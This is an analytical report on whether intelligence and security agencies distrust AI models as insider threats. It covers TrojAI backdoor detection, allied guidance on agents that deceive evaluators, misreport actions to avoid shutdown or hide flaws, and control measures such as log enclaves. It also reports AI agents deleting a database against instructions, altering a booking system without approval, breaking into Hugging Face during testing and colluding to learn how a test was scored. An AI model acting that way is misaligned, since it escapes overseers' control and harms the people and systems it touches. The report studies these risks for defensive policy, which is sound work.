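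Other parts of the government are taking similar steps. Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, is building a registry of every AI model in its environment, according to Shrader. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, controls access by identity and divides its systems into small segments, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026* (2026). But these measures are part of "zero trust", a computer security approach that many companies also follow, so they may owe little to counterintelligence. They have also met little resistance so far. James Grimsley of US Transportation Command told the conference that securing agents feels manageable today largely because most organisations do not have any running on their networks.

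Officials at the same event also pressed for wider access. Mathew himself called for a platform for rapid data-sharing (Jamison, 2026, *DIA, SOCOM Leaders Call for Faster Intelligence, Secure Networks*), and the head of Strategic Command wanted to break down the "stovepipes" that keep data apart. Officials can sincerely want both limits and speed, but an officer with minutes to find a target will see a compartment mostly as a delay. Greg Ryckman, a deputy director at Mathew's agency, has complained that valuable intelligence sits in disconnected systems while the time for acting on it shrinks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*.

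The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief AI officer, Robert Kinney, said in April that the agency intended to tie its applications together and build agents (Edwards, 2026, *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's Digital Modernization Accelerator for AI*). By August the agency was adopting an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, and Kinney said that how its agents should interact with one another still needed work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. He called this a matter of "tradecraft", the intelligence officer's word for professional method, which suggests that he doesn't regard it as a purely technical question. The agency is making these connections while it is still deciding what the agents may do with them.

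Agents that maintain computer systems may have wider access than agents that read intelligence. Shrader reports that the agency is piloting a platform of agents that continuously scans its systems, patches flaws and documents the security controls. Software that repairs a system usually needs permission to alter it, the kind of administrator's access that Snowden and Schulte had. An agency could confine each summarising agent to a single compartment and still give a maintenance agent a way into most compartments.

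### Failures that secrecy hides

Compartments also restrict reports of an agent's failures. Suppose the agent in the shipping compartment copies a line from the telephone tap into a file that outsiders can open. A full report of the incident has to describe what the agent leaked, so the report is as secret as the tap. Our missile analyst's office runs the same model but is not allowed to read the report.

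An outside evaluator who wanted to study the failure would need a clearance and then admission to the compartment. Even the government's watchdog on secrecy, the Information Security Oversight Office, can face limits. For special access programmes, the White House's secrecy order lets an agency head restrict the office's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone in extremely sensitive cases. Neither is likely to be an expert on language models. Some of these programmes' networks may also lack monitoring software, so there may be no complete record to inspect.

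The June memorandum does little to open this up. Officials must send standard methods for testing AI to the White House for review, and will publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from spills and malfunctions, but no other published clause uses the term. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it. Another presidential order, signed that month, sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). There are good reasons not to publish which models are best at this, but a hospital choosing between the same models may not get to see the results.

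Secrecy probably does the most harm in the relationship between the agency and the developer. To correct a model's behaviour, a developer needs to see what the model did, but here the transcript is full of secrets. A company with no cleared staff inside the compartment would learn, at most, that something had gone wrong, and might go on supplying the faulty model to other agencies and the public. The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects the agency from vendor interference but adds a step before any repair.

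The secrecy order forbids officials to classify anything to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, and it expects people who hold wrongly classified information to challenge the decision. These rules offer limited protection, because the report on the shipping agent would be properly secret whatever anybody's motives, and only people already entitled to read it could object. The CIA's internal report on Vault 7 took 32 months to reach the public. By contrast, Mathew could draw lessons from the AI companies' failures at a conference attended by vendors and trade reporters because those failures were already public.

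Agencies could share much more without exposing a source. A warning about the shipping agent need only give the model and version, the kind of instruction that triggered the behaviour and what the agent did, with no mention of Iran, ships or telephones. Under the secrecy order, officials are already supposed to prepare versions at the lowest possible classification whenever practicable. Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer for the intelligence agencies as a whole, told the Tampa conference that agencies must make sure incidents reach the appropriate organisations, though he was talking about cybersecurity in general. As the commission described in 2004, the obstacle is that an officer who writes the shareable version takes a personal risk of revealing too much, while nobody is likely to reprimand him for leaving the report in the compartment.

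## What security agencies have warned about and restricted

According to the argument's third premise, counterintelligence habits lead agencies to limit AI. If that is true, some of those limits should be visible in what the agencies have published and done. The public record contains a ban by the US Space Force, a long research programme on tampered models, several sets of advice, and two speeches by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Most of this material is not binding, and only some of it concerns what a model might do on its own.

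### The Space Force's ban on chatbots

On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, sent staff a memo forbidding them to use web-based generative AI tools such as ChatGPT on government computers without formal approval. Reuters reported the memo that October and quoted its reason, "data aggregation risks". Security officers have long worried that facts that are harmless one at a time can reveal a secret when combined, and a company that runs a chatbot can collect whatever its users type.

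The memo restricted the service's own staff. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief whose company, Ask Sage, supplied one of the tools, said it affected at least 500 Space Force users. He complained to defence officials that the decision would put the United States years behind China.

In June 2024 the Department of the Air Force opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot on the Pentagon's unclassified network, to the Air Force and Space Force. GenAI.mil followed for the whole Pentagon in December 2025. Staff got chatbots back once the text they typed stayed on a government network, so the pause was a precaution against leaks. Costa's stated reason would not have stopped the Space Force from giving a misaligned model the same work on a closed network.

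### The search for tampered models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in AI models, in 2019. This was well before those agencies had chatbots. The organisers trained large batches of models, planted a backdoor in some of them, and asked competing teams to build software that could identify the backdoored ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology scored the results.

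Some teams looked for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in a model's weights. Others used trigger inversion, in which software searches for an input that makes the model's behaviour change suddenly. The programme's final report, published early in 2026, describes these methods as foundations and lists problems that remain unsolved. "Natural" Trojans, weaknesses that behave like planted backdoors although nobody planted them, complicate detection. An agency whose detector raises an alarm would therefore still have to find out whether an enemy was responsible.

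TrojAI is good evidence that American intelligence was suspicious early on of AI models themselves, and not just the networks they ran on. But it was worried about enemies tampering with the models. Natural Trojans are closer to misalignment because they arise without an enemy, but a misaligned model may have no fixed trigger for Trojan-detection software to find. TrojAI was also a research programme, and it didn't bar agencies from using unchecked models.

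### AI in the advice on human insiders

The June 2026 bulletin from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center deals mainly with AI as a way for employees to leak secrets, typically by putting sensitive material into unapproved tools. It directs employees to GenAI.mil instead, which is sensible advice about leaks but also brings more of the Pentagon's work to the models on that platform. The bulletin gives less attention to whether a model could itself be an insider threat, a question the agency's staff might be expected to ask because their job includes spotting insiders before they do harm.

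DCSA's *DITMAC releases new insider threat podcast, "Beyond the Bulletin"* (2025) describes the bulletin as a monthly newsletter. The bulletin is not an order, but employees who paste secrets into a public chatbot are still breaking older, binding rules.

The bulletin does mention AI agents, in a survey figure that others have begun to repeat. According to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, the centre found that 44 per cent of the organisations surveyed had minimal or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. Gary Barlet, who wrote the article, works for Illumio, which sells the kind of network segmentation he recommends. His wording suggests that the centre ran the survey itself, but he doesn't name the survey or describe the organisations that answered it. They could be banks, retailers or defence contractors. The figure is therefore poor evidence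 about security agencies. It also measures whether organisations can monitor their AI agents, not whether they distrust them.

DCSA also uses AI to look for insider threats. James Shappell, who directs its insider-threat centre, told a webinar that the agency was using AI to detect problems earlier while keeping a human in the loop, MeriTalk reported. Because such a model influences which employees come under suspicion, its trustworthiness matters much more than that of a chatbot that shortens emails.

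The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, CISA wrote it for security and personnel staff. The guide is voluntary, and any organisation can use it. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the guide's account of insider threats includes negligence and accidents as well as malice. That account would also cover a machine that causes unintentional harm.

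CISA's new material on AI has a narrower subject. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive employees, which would include a criminal who fakes a manager's voice. In such a case the model does what its user wants, so this is not one of the four dangers that might make an officer distrust his own AI system. The article also quotes security executives who went further than CISA. Rex Booth of SailPoint counts AI agents among an organisation's insiders, and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust warns that agents with broad, lasting permissions can expose data without any human intending it. Both companies sell access-control products, so they have a commercial reason to widen the definition of an insider, but the point about permissions is sound.

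SecureWorld also reports that CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception granted by the department. The case shows how easily a senior official can get an exemption from a rule that everyone else has to follow, though one official's conduct is weak evidence about the whole agency.

### The allied guidance on AI agents

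Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, went much further in the spring of 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. All of them except CISA belong to signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept communications. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in a note to clients titled *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes the document as the allies' first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents.

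The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

They sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. A calendar bot might be able to read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.
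- Design and configuration risks come from careless set-up. A system might check an agent's permissions when it starts and never again, so that an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date.
- Behaviour risks are the ways in which an agent may act unexpectedly, do harm or become open to exploitation.
- Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another, so that one agent's invented fact becomes another agent's starting point.
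- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent caused an error, because the decision passed through several of them and the logs are incomplete or too long to read.

In their discussion of behaviour, the agencies describe how misalignment can arise without an enemy's involvement. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. They write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", giving false information or hiding their real abilities and intentions. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a security weakness and conceal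 it.

A counterintelligence officer would recognise most of that list, and the agencies' endorsement of it is the strongest published support for the third premise. The agencies also admit that the limits of existing tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They respond by keeping agents away from anything that matters, which is the nearest equivalent in the public record to adjudicators denying access to a person they have doubts about.

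Much of the guidance, however, is about attackers. Each of the five categories comes with an invented scenario, and in none of them does a model turn against its user on its own. In the behaviour scenario, a malicious human insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent obeys because its permissions allow it. The agencies use the phrase "insider threat" for an agent that an attacker has compromised, but they don't make that comparison in their pages on deception.

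The recommended controls reach further than the scenarios do. The agencies want organisations to:

- keep agents in enclaves where they cannot write to the logs
- hold any request to delete a log until a person has approved it
- forbid agents to change their own privileges
- flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does
- lower an agent's trust score, and so its access, when it behaves oddly.

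The last of these resembles continuous vetting. The ban on writing to the logs would work the same way against an agent hijacked by a hacker as against one that was misaligned from the start. That is a strength of the guidance, because a manager who thinks deceptive AI is far-fetched may still worry about hackers.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to an incident that ABC News had reported a day earlier. According to the report, somebody's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The directorate treated the episode as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming. The harm was small, but an intelligence agency had publicly attributed an incident to an AI agent's own conduct rather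 than to a hacker or foreign service.

### Whether the agencies must follow their own advice

The guidance is advice to government, critical infrastructure and industry, and carries a disclaimer that it is general in nature. The NSA (2026) says that users of agents, including those in the defence sector, "are encouraged" to review it and adopt its measures. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and a 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA a similar power over national security systems, but the two American agencies published this as guidance.

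Taken literally, the limit to non-sensitive tasks would rule out most of what security agencies want agents for. Summarising secret reports for our missile analyst, for example, is sensitive work. The agencies write at the start of the document that agents increasingly operate in defence and support mission-critical capabilities, and they don't ask anybody to withdraw them. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for exploitable weaknesses in the month the guidance came out. It isn't clear whether the model was working as an agent. Tight controls might make such work defensible, but few people would call it low-risk.

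The restriction also weakens later in the document. In the introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but in the conclusion they tell them to begin with such tasks. The section on deployment describes how to increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and the agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which need the agreement of several agents and a human. These passages are consistent if the limit is meant to last until security standards mature. But nobody has defined how mature the standards have to be, and an official who wants to put an agent on sensitive work next year can find a procedure for it in the document.

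The announcements differ in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told readers to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The NSA's press release and the notice from CISA (2026) omit that limit, although CISA repeats the advice against broad access. The omission may mean nothing, since short announcements have to leave something out, but that limit would have been the hardest part of the advice to reconcile with the Pentagon's own plans.

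Some of the guidance may become binding through contracts. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring note that Congress has told the Pentagon to draw its coming security requirements for AI purchases from existing cyber security documents as far as feasible, and they think this guidance may well be among them. Such contract terms could require vendors to supply logs, tests and ways to interrupt an agent, but they would not require the agency buying the agent to keep it on low-risk work, because the customer makes that decision.

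### MI5 on AI that might evade control

In his annual speech on threats to Britain on 16 October 2025, MI5 director general Ken McCallum warned that AI systems acting on their own might one day "evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes the passage at length. McCallum said that he was not forecasting Hollywood plots and was on the whole an optimist about technology. He added that AI might never "mean" any harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The American definition of an insider similarly sets motive aside with the words "wittingly or unwittingly".

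McCallum's warning was early. The Library's briefing for a January 2026 debate reported that experts agreed no existing system could undermine human control, though some of the abilities needed to do so were improving. The risk he described also involved no foreign intelligence service, which makes his speech an unusually clear case of a counterintelligence chief extending suspicion to AI itself. In the same speech he said that Britain's security services were already using AI to make their work more effective (Insurance Journal, 2025). He announced no limit on that use, and a speech could not have restricted how anyone else used AI.

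Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, cited the speech when he asked the government what it was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The Library explains that Britain has no law specific to AI and relies on existing regulators and voluntary principles. MI5's contribution in 2025 was mostly to say that the danger McCallum described should be counted among the threats to the country. The AI Security Institute, a civilian body that tests models, does most of the government's practical work on it. One of the Institute's teams designs systems in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour for people to audit, and another funds alignment research.

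The Library distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it properly. They may do so because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, because they trust it too much, or because competitors are automating faster. McCallum described the active kind. An agency on guard against a model that plots could still lose control passively, with no culprit for its counterintelligence staff to find.

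McCallum was more direct a year later, in a speech on 13 October 2026. He spoke of risks "posed by AI itself: what those working in the field call the alignment problem", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He said humans had never faced an actor that could out-think them, and that the possibility of facing one deserved the serious attention it was getting, including inside MI5. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, which will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

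Most of what he said about AI that day still concerned people who misuse it. He said terrorists had tried to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attacks, and he put the most emphasis on its potential to help someone make biological weapons. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, also emphasises cyber attacks, terrorists and hostile states. The new centre may eventually examine the models that MI5 uses, but its announced purpose is to assess the risks from AI as it develops, which is a different task from deciding which files MI5's own models may read.

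### Where the suspicion of models comes from

The Space Force and DCSA were guarding against leaks, and IARPA against tampering. CISA's insider guide deals with people who use AI to fool employees. Only the allied guidance and MI5's speeches deal directly with a model that misbehaves on its own. The only measure that bound an agency's own staff, the Space Force's, was about leaks.

The offices that wrote about human insiders in 2026 said the least about models as insiders, even though an allied document had described deceptive agents that spring. CISA had put its name to that document, but its own guide on insiders, published four months later, left the subject out. The allied guidance says organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". It adds that rules designed for people don't always suit agents.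 These views are defensible, but they assign the problem to computer security staff rather than to the people who investigate spies. The guidance also takes much of its vocabulary, including "specification gaming", from AI research.

This is a problem for the argument that counterintelligence culture will make agencies careful. That argument assumes that agencies extend their suspicion of people to models, but the published record suggests that much of their suspicion of models came from AI researchers through the agencies' cyber defence staff, who could just as easily have passed it to a bank or a hospital. Because these staff work inside intelligence agencies and hold clearances, they may well be readier than most to believe that a model that passes a test is hiding its intentions, but the guidance contains no evidence on this. McCallum's two speeches fit the argument better, since his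 service catches spies, but both come from one man.

The public record makes agencies look more interested in advising others than in restricting themselves, because a guide for water companies has to be public, while a decision to keep a model out of a classified compartment would normally be secret. Refusals to grant an authority to operate, and the conditions attached when one is granted, would be much better evidence, but agencies rarely publish them. Agencies may restrict their own models more tightly than outsiders can see. Their public plans suggest the opposite, since the Pentagon already lets staff build agents that work with some of its most sensitive unclassified data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency is preparing to build its own agents.

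## Whether security agencies trust AI less than civilian users do

The argument's fourth premise is that security agencies become suspicious of AI sooner or more strongly than civilian users do. The agencies' warnings cannot show this, because a bank may have reached the same view a year earlier without saying so publicly. The best test would be to give the same AI agent to groups of counterintelligence officers and hospital managers, have it misreport some of its work, and see which group noticed first and which took away its access. No such experiment seems to be public. Researchers have instead studied how ordinary people, cadets and officers use automated advice, and officials have published figures on how many of their staff use AI.

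### Experiments on automated advice

People who work with automated advice can make two opposite errors, and either can be fatal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. In 1988, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

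In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Each participant had at most ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave advice that could be wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

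Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle about 25 per cent, and those with the most background about 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds inside security agencies, an officer's knowledge of AI may matter more than years of counterintelligence experience. An agency that gives hundreds of thousands of people a chatbot and a short course could even be moving many of them towards the level of knowledge at which people rely on AI most.

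But everyone in this experiment was a member of the public. Horowitz and Kahn thought that acceptable because they saw no reason to expect military staff to perform the task differently, a view that conflicts with the fourth premise.

Kahn and Horowitz then tested the assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

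The cadets were therefore harder for a faulty machine to mislead, but they were about as wary of human advice. They changed their answer after 6.5 per cent of the AI's recommendations and 6.1 per cent of the human analyst's, compared with 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Relying on testing is sensible with a radar, but if a model behaved well because it had recognised a test, it would lead the cadets to trust the model when they should not.

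The cadets' opinions of AI fit this reading. They worried more about its dangers than the civilians did, and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Yet they mostly rejected the statement that AI is "sinister", while the civilians on balance slightly agreed with it. Kahn and her colleagues conclude that the cadets doubt how well AI performs without attributing malice to it. Counterintelligence officers are supposed to worry about both poor performance and malice.

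One published result is probably misleading. The researchers report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make the two groups equally averse to it. But the number of trials, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, is almost exactly what it would be if every easier round with AI advice were counted. The figure therefore seems to include trials in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

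The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The cadets took it three years later, while still students at an academy that teaches them about AI.

### Officers and national security professionals

Studies of people who already do the job are rarer. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The armed forces choose their generals and admirals from these officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI system, randomly varied nine features of the system, and asked how much they trusted each version.

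On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted a system more if people kept some control over it and if international rules governed its use. They trusted systems most for collecting intelligence, at 0.68, and significantly less for carrying out strikes. This doesn't fit the expectation that suspicion is strongest in intelligence work, although the gap may reflect the fact that a mistaken strike is worse than a mistaken report.

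Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer could give a system a high score without considering whether it might deceive him. The survey also included no civilians, so its results can't establish whether 0.59 is low or high by civilian standards.

Officers' distrust of AI may not restrain them from using it. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a powerful rival. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem.

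Israeli military personnel were more hesitant to rely on a targeting AI than many critics of military AI had expected. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 of them in two experiments, using a close copy of an AI system that recommends military targets. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The aversion shrank when the system explained its recommendations. That is reassuring only if the explanations are honest, and a model could give persuasive explanations that hide its real reasons.

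People may also behave differently in a war. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that *Black Box Warfare* itself cites reports from Gaza that many operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and her colleagues think the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the commanders' rules mattered more than the operators' attitudes. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), such systems also increase the number of lawful targets and the speed of attack. An operator who remained just as sceptical would then have less time for each target.

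The closest evidence for this comparison predates today's chatbots. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for tasks including estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. But experienced professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. NSI's summary of a talk by Logg identifies them as national security professionals.

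The security staff studied by Logg and her colleagues discounted a machine's advice more than civilians did, but their forecasts became less accurate as a result. The researchers attributed the difference to expertise in forecasting. They compared the professionals with lay people, so civilians who forecast for a living, such as those who price insurance or predict sales, might discount an algorithm just as heavily. The aircraft experiment also suggests that people rely less on a machine when they think they are good at the task themselves, since participants who got every practice round right were less likely to follow the AI than those who got every one wrong. If so, an intelligence analyst might resist a model's forecast about the country she specializes in but accept its summary of ten thousand documents that she has no time to read.

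Doubts about a model's competence can distract from doubts about its loyalty. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's own journal, Pfaff (2026) wrote that AI cannot think and that a language model generates patterns without producing new knowledge. The article's publication there suggests that scepticism about AI is respectable in American intelligence. But an analyst who believes that a model cannot reason has little cause to suspect it of hiding anything. Results from realistic simulations, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, suggest that people may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight, which might also reflect either caution or indifference.

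### How fast organisations have adopted AI

If security agencies trust AI less, they might adopt it later, adopt it more slowly, or give it less access to what matters. The Pentagon did start late. It opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had only about 80,000 AI users that month, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that he described the effort as trying to "catch up" with what was basic in the commercial world.

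Adoption then moved very quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million users in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of August the department put the figure at 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million. That is 57 per cent in under nine months. Orders from above explain some of the speed, but staff who deeply distrusted AI would probably have taken it up more slowly. The sharp rise after the platform opened suggests that a lack of approved tools had held people back more than reluctance had.

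At 57 per cent, the Pentagon looks keener on AI than business does. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) draws on Census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

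The figures are not directly comparable, however, because the surveys count companies and the Pentagon counts people. The surveys would count the Pentagon as a single organisation that had adopted AI, just as they would count a company in which one office in twenty used it. A comparison by the Pentagon's method would require the share of all company employees who had ever opened an approved AI tool. The Census figures also cover many small firms, which are poor comparisons for an organisation of 3 million people.

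The Pentagon's usage figures are also less impressive than they look. Its AI office said in June that more than 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026), a total that includes anyone who tried it even once. In the same statement, the office reported tens of millions of prompts. Even 90 million would be about 56 per user over six months, or roughly two a week.

The same caution applies to the number of agents. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that staff created more than 103,000 of them in under five weeks and ran about 1.1 million sessions with them. That is an average of about eleven sessions per agent, so many were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. By late June the total had reached the hundreds of thousands. Nobody has published a comparable count for companies, and an "agent"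 that a clerk sets up in ten minutes may have little in common with the systems McKinsey asked about.

### How much access they have granted

The sensitivity of the data an agency gives a model is a better sign of trust than the number of people who use it. Besides running models on classified networks, the Pentagon lets its staff use AI agents to handle sensitive unclassified data, for example to draft reports on completed operations. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Navy has designated GenAI.mil as its main service for controlled unclassified information, and that a developer has reportedly used Pentagon data to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Training leaves traces in a model's weights, so fine-tuning on this data is a serious step for an organisation that relies on keeping information in separate compartments.

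The CIA started using AI earlier and has said less about it. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarised unclassified material and public or commercial data, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised analysts AI "co-workers" and said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the co-workers will be built into the agency's analysis software and help with basic tasks, and officers will eventually run teams of AI agents. Ellis said the co-workers would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

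A suspicious intelligence service might well start with public data and simple tasks and add more as it learned, but so might a law firm with no counterintelligence experience. The CIA's plan would be evidence of special caution if the agency had set conditions that a model must meet before moving to the next stage, and stronger evidence if it had ever moved a model back a stage. Ellis's published remarks and the user counts don't show whether it has done either.

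Companies' surveys rarely cover what an agent can access, so the evidence on civilian users is largely anecdotal. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) describes an agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory let an agent manage her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her inbox. No comparable incident at a security agency is widely known, but outsiders would hear about a deleted database at the Defense Intelligence Agency much later than one at Replit, if at all.

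### Distrust and other causes of delay

In a May 2026 paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood criticizes the slow adoption of AI agents but calls the security concerns behind the delay "legitimate". These include agents' unpredictable behavior and the risk that an enemy could poison a model or hijack an agent. Mahmood cites the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which says such concerns are hindering adoption in federal agencies.

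This is evidence of caution, some of it about how the agents themselves behave, but it doesn't show that the caution comes from counterintelligence. One official whom Mahmood cites on the need for stronger safeguards is the chief AI officer of the Department of Labor, which does no counterintelligence work. The Pentagon appears in the paper mainly because Emil Michael worries about model poisoning and about insiders at AI companies who might tamper with a model on an enemy's behalf. Yet the Pentagon's staff had already built more than 100,000 agents by the time the paper came out. If civilian departments were hesitating more than the Pentagon was, that would count against the idea that security agencies trust AI less.

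Mahmood does not try to separate these concerns from the agencies' general aversion to risk. Doing so would be difficult, because the ordinary obstacles to buying technology for a secret organisation can look very much like caution:

- Procurement is slow for every kind of software. If an agency takes two years to buy a new payroll system, two years to buy an AI model tells an outsider nothing about its opinion of AI.
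- A network with no connection to the internet needs its own copy of the model, its own computers and cleared staff to maintain them. The delay will tend to be longest on the most secret networks, which is also where a distrustful agency would hold back most.
- An application for an authority to operate may wait for months because an official doubts the model, or because he has forty other applications on his desk.

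OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would be added to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon announced that its staff would have access on 31 August, more than six months later. The reason for the delay is unclear, but general distrust of commercial models probably doesn't explain it, since Google's Gemini had been on the platform from the start. xAI's Grok joined on the same day as ChatGPT, which looks more like the result of a shared approval or engineering process than of a judgement about either model.

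If an agency's records were open to inspection, it would be easier to tell whether doubt or workload had delayed an approval. An assessor who doubted a model would have sent the application back with questions about its behaviour, asked for more tests, or approved it with fewer permissions than the applicant wanted, while one who was only busy would have approved it unchanged when its turn came. Either delay keeps a model away from secrets for a while, but only doubt would still restrain its use once applications were processed faster.

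### The incidents of summer 2026

Comparing reactions to the same event is fairer, because everyone received much the same news at about the same time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that the main purpose had been to find out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

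No user had asked these agents to attack anyone. They worked together to misuse access granted for another purpose, as insider threats do, which makes their behavior a clear warning for counterintelligence officers.

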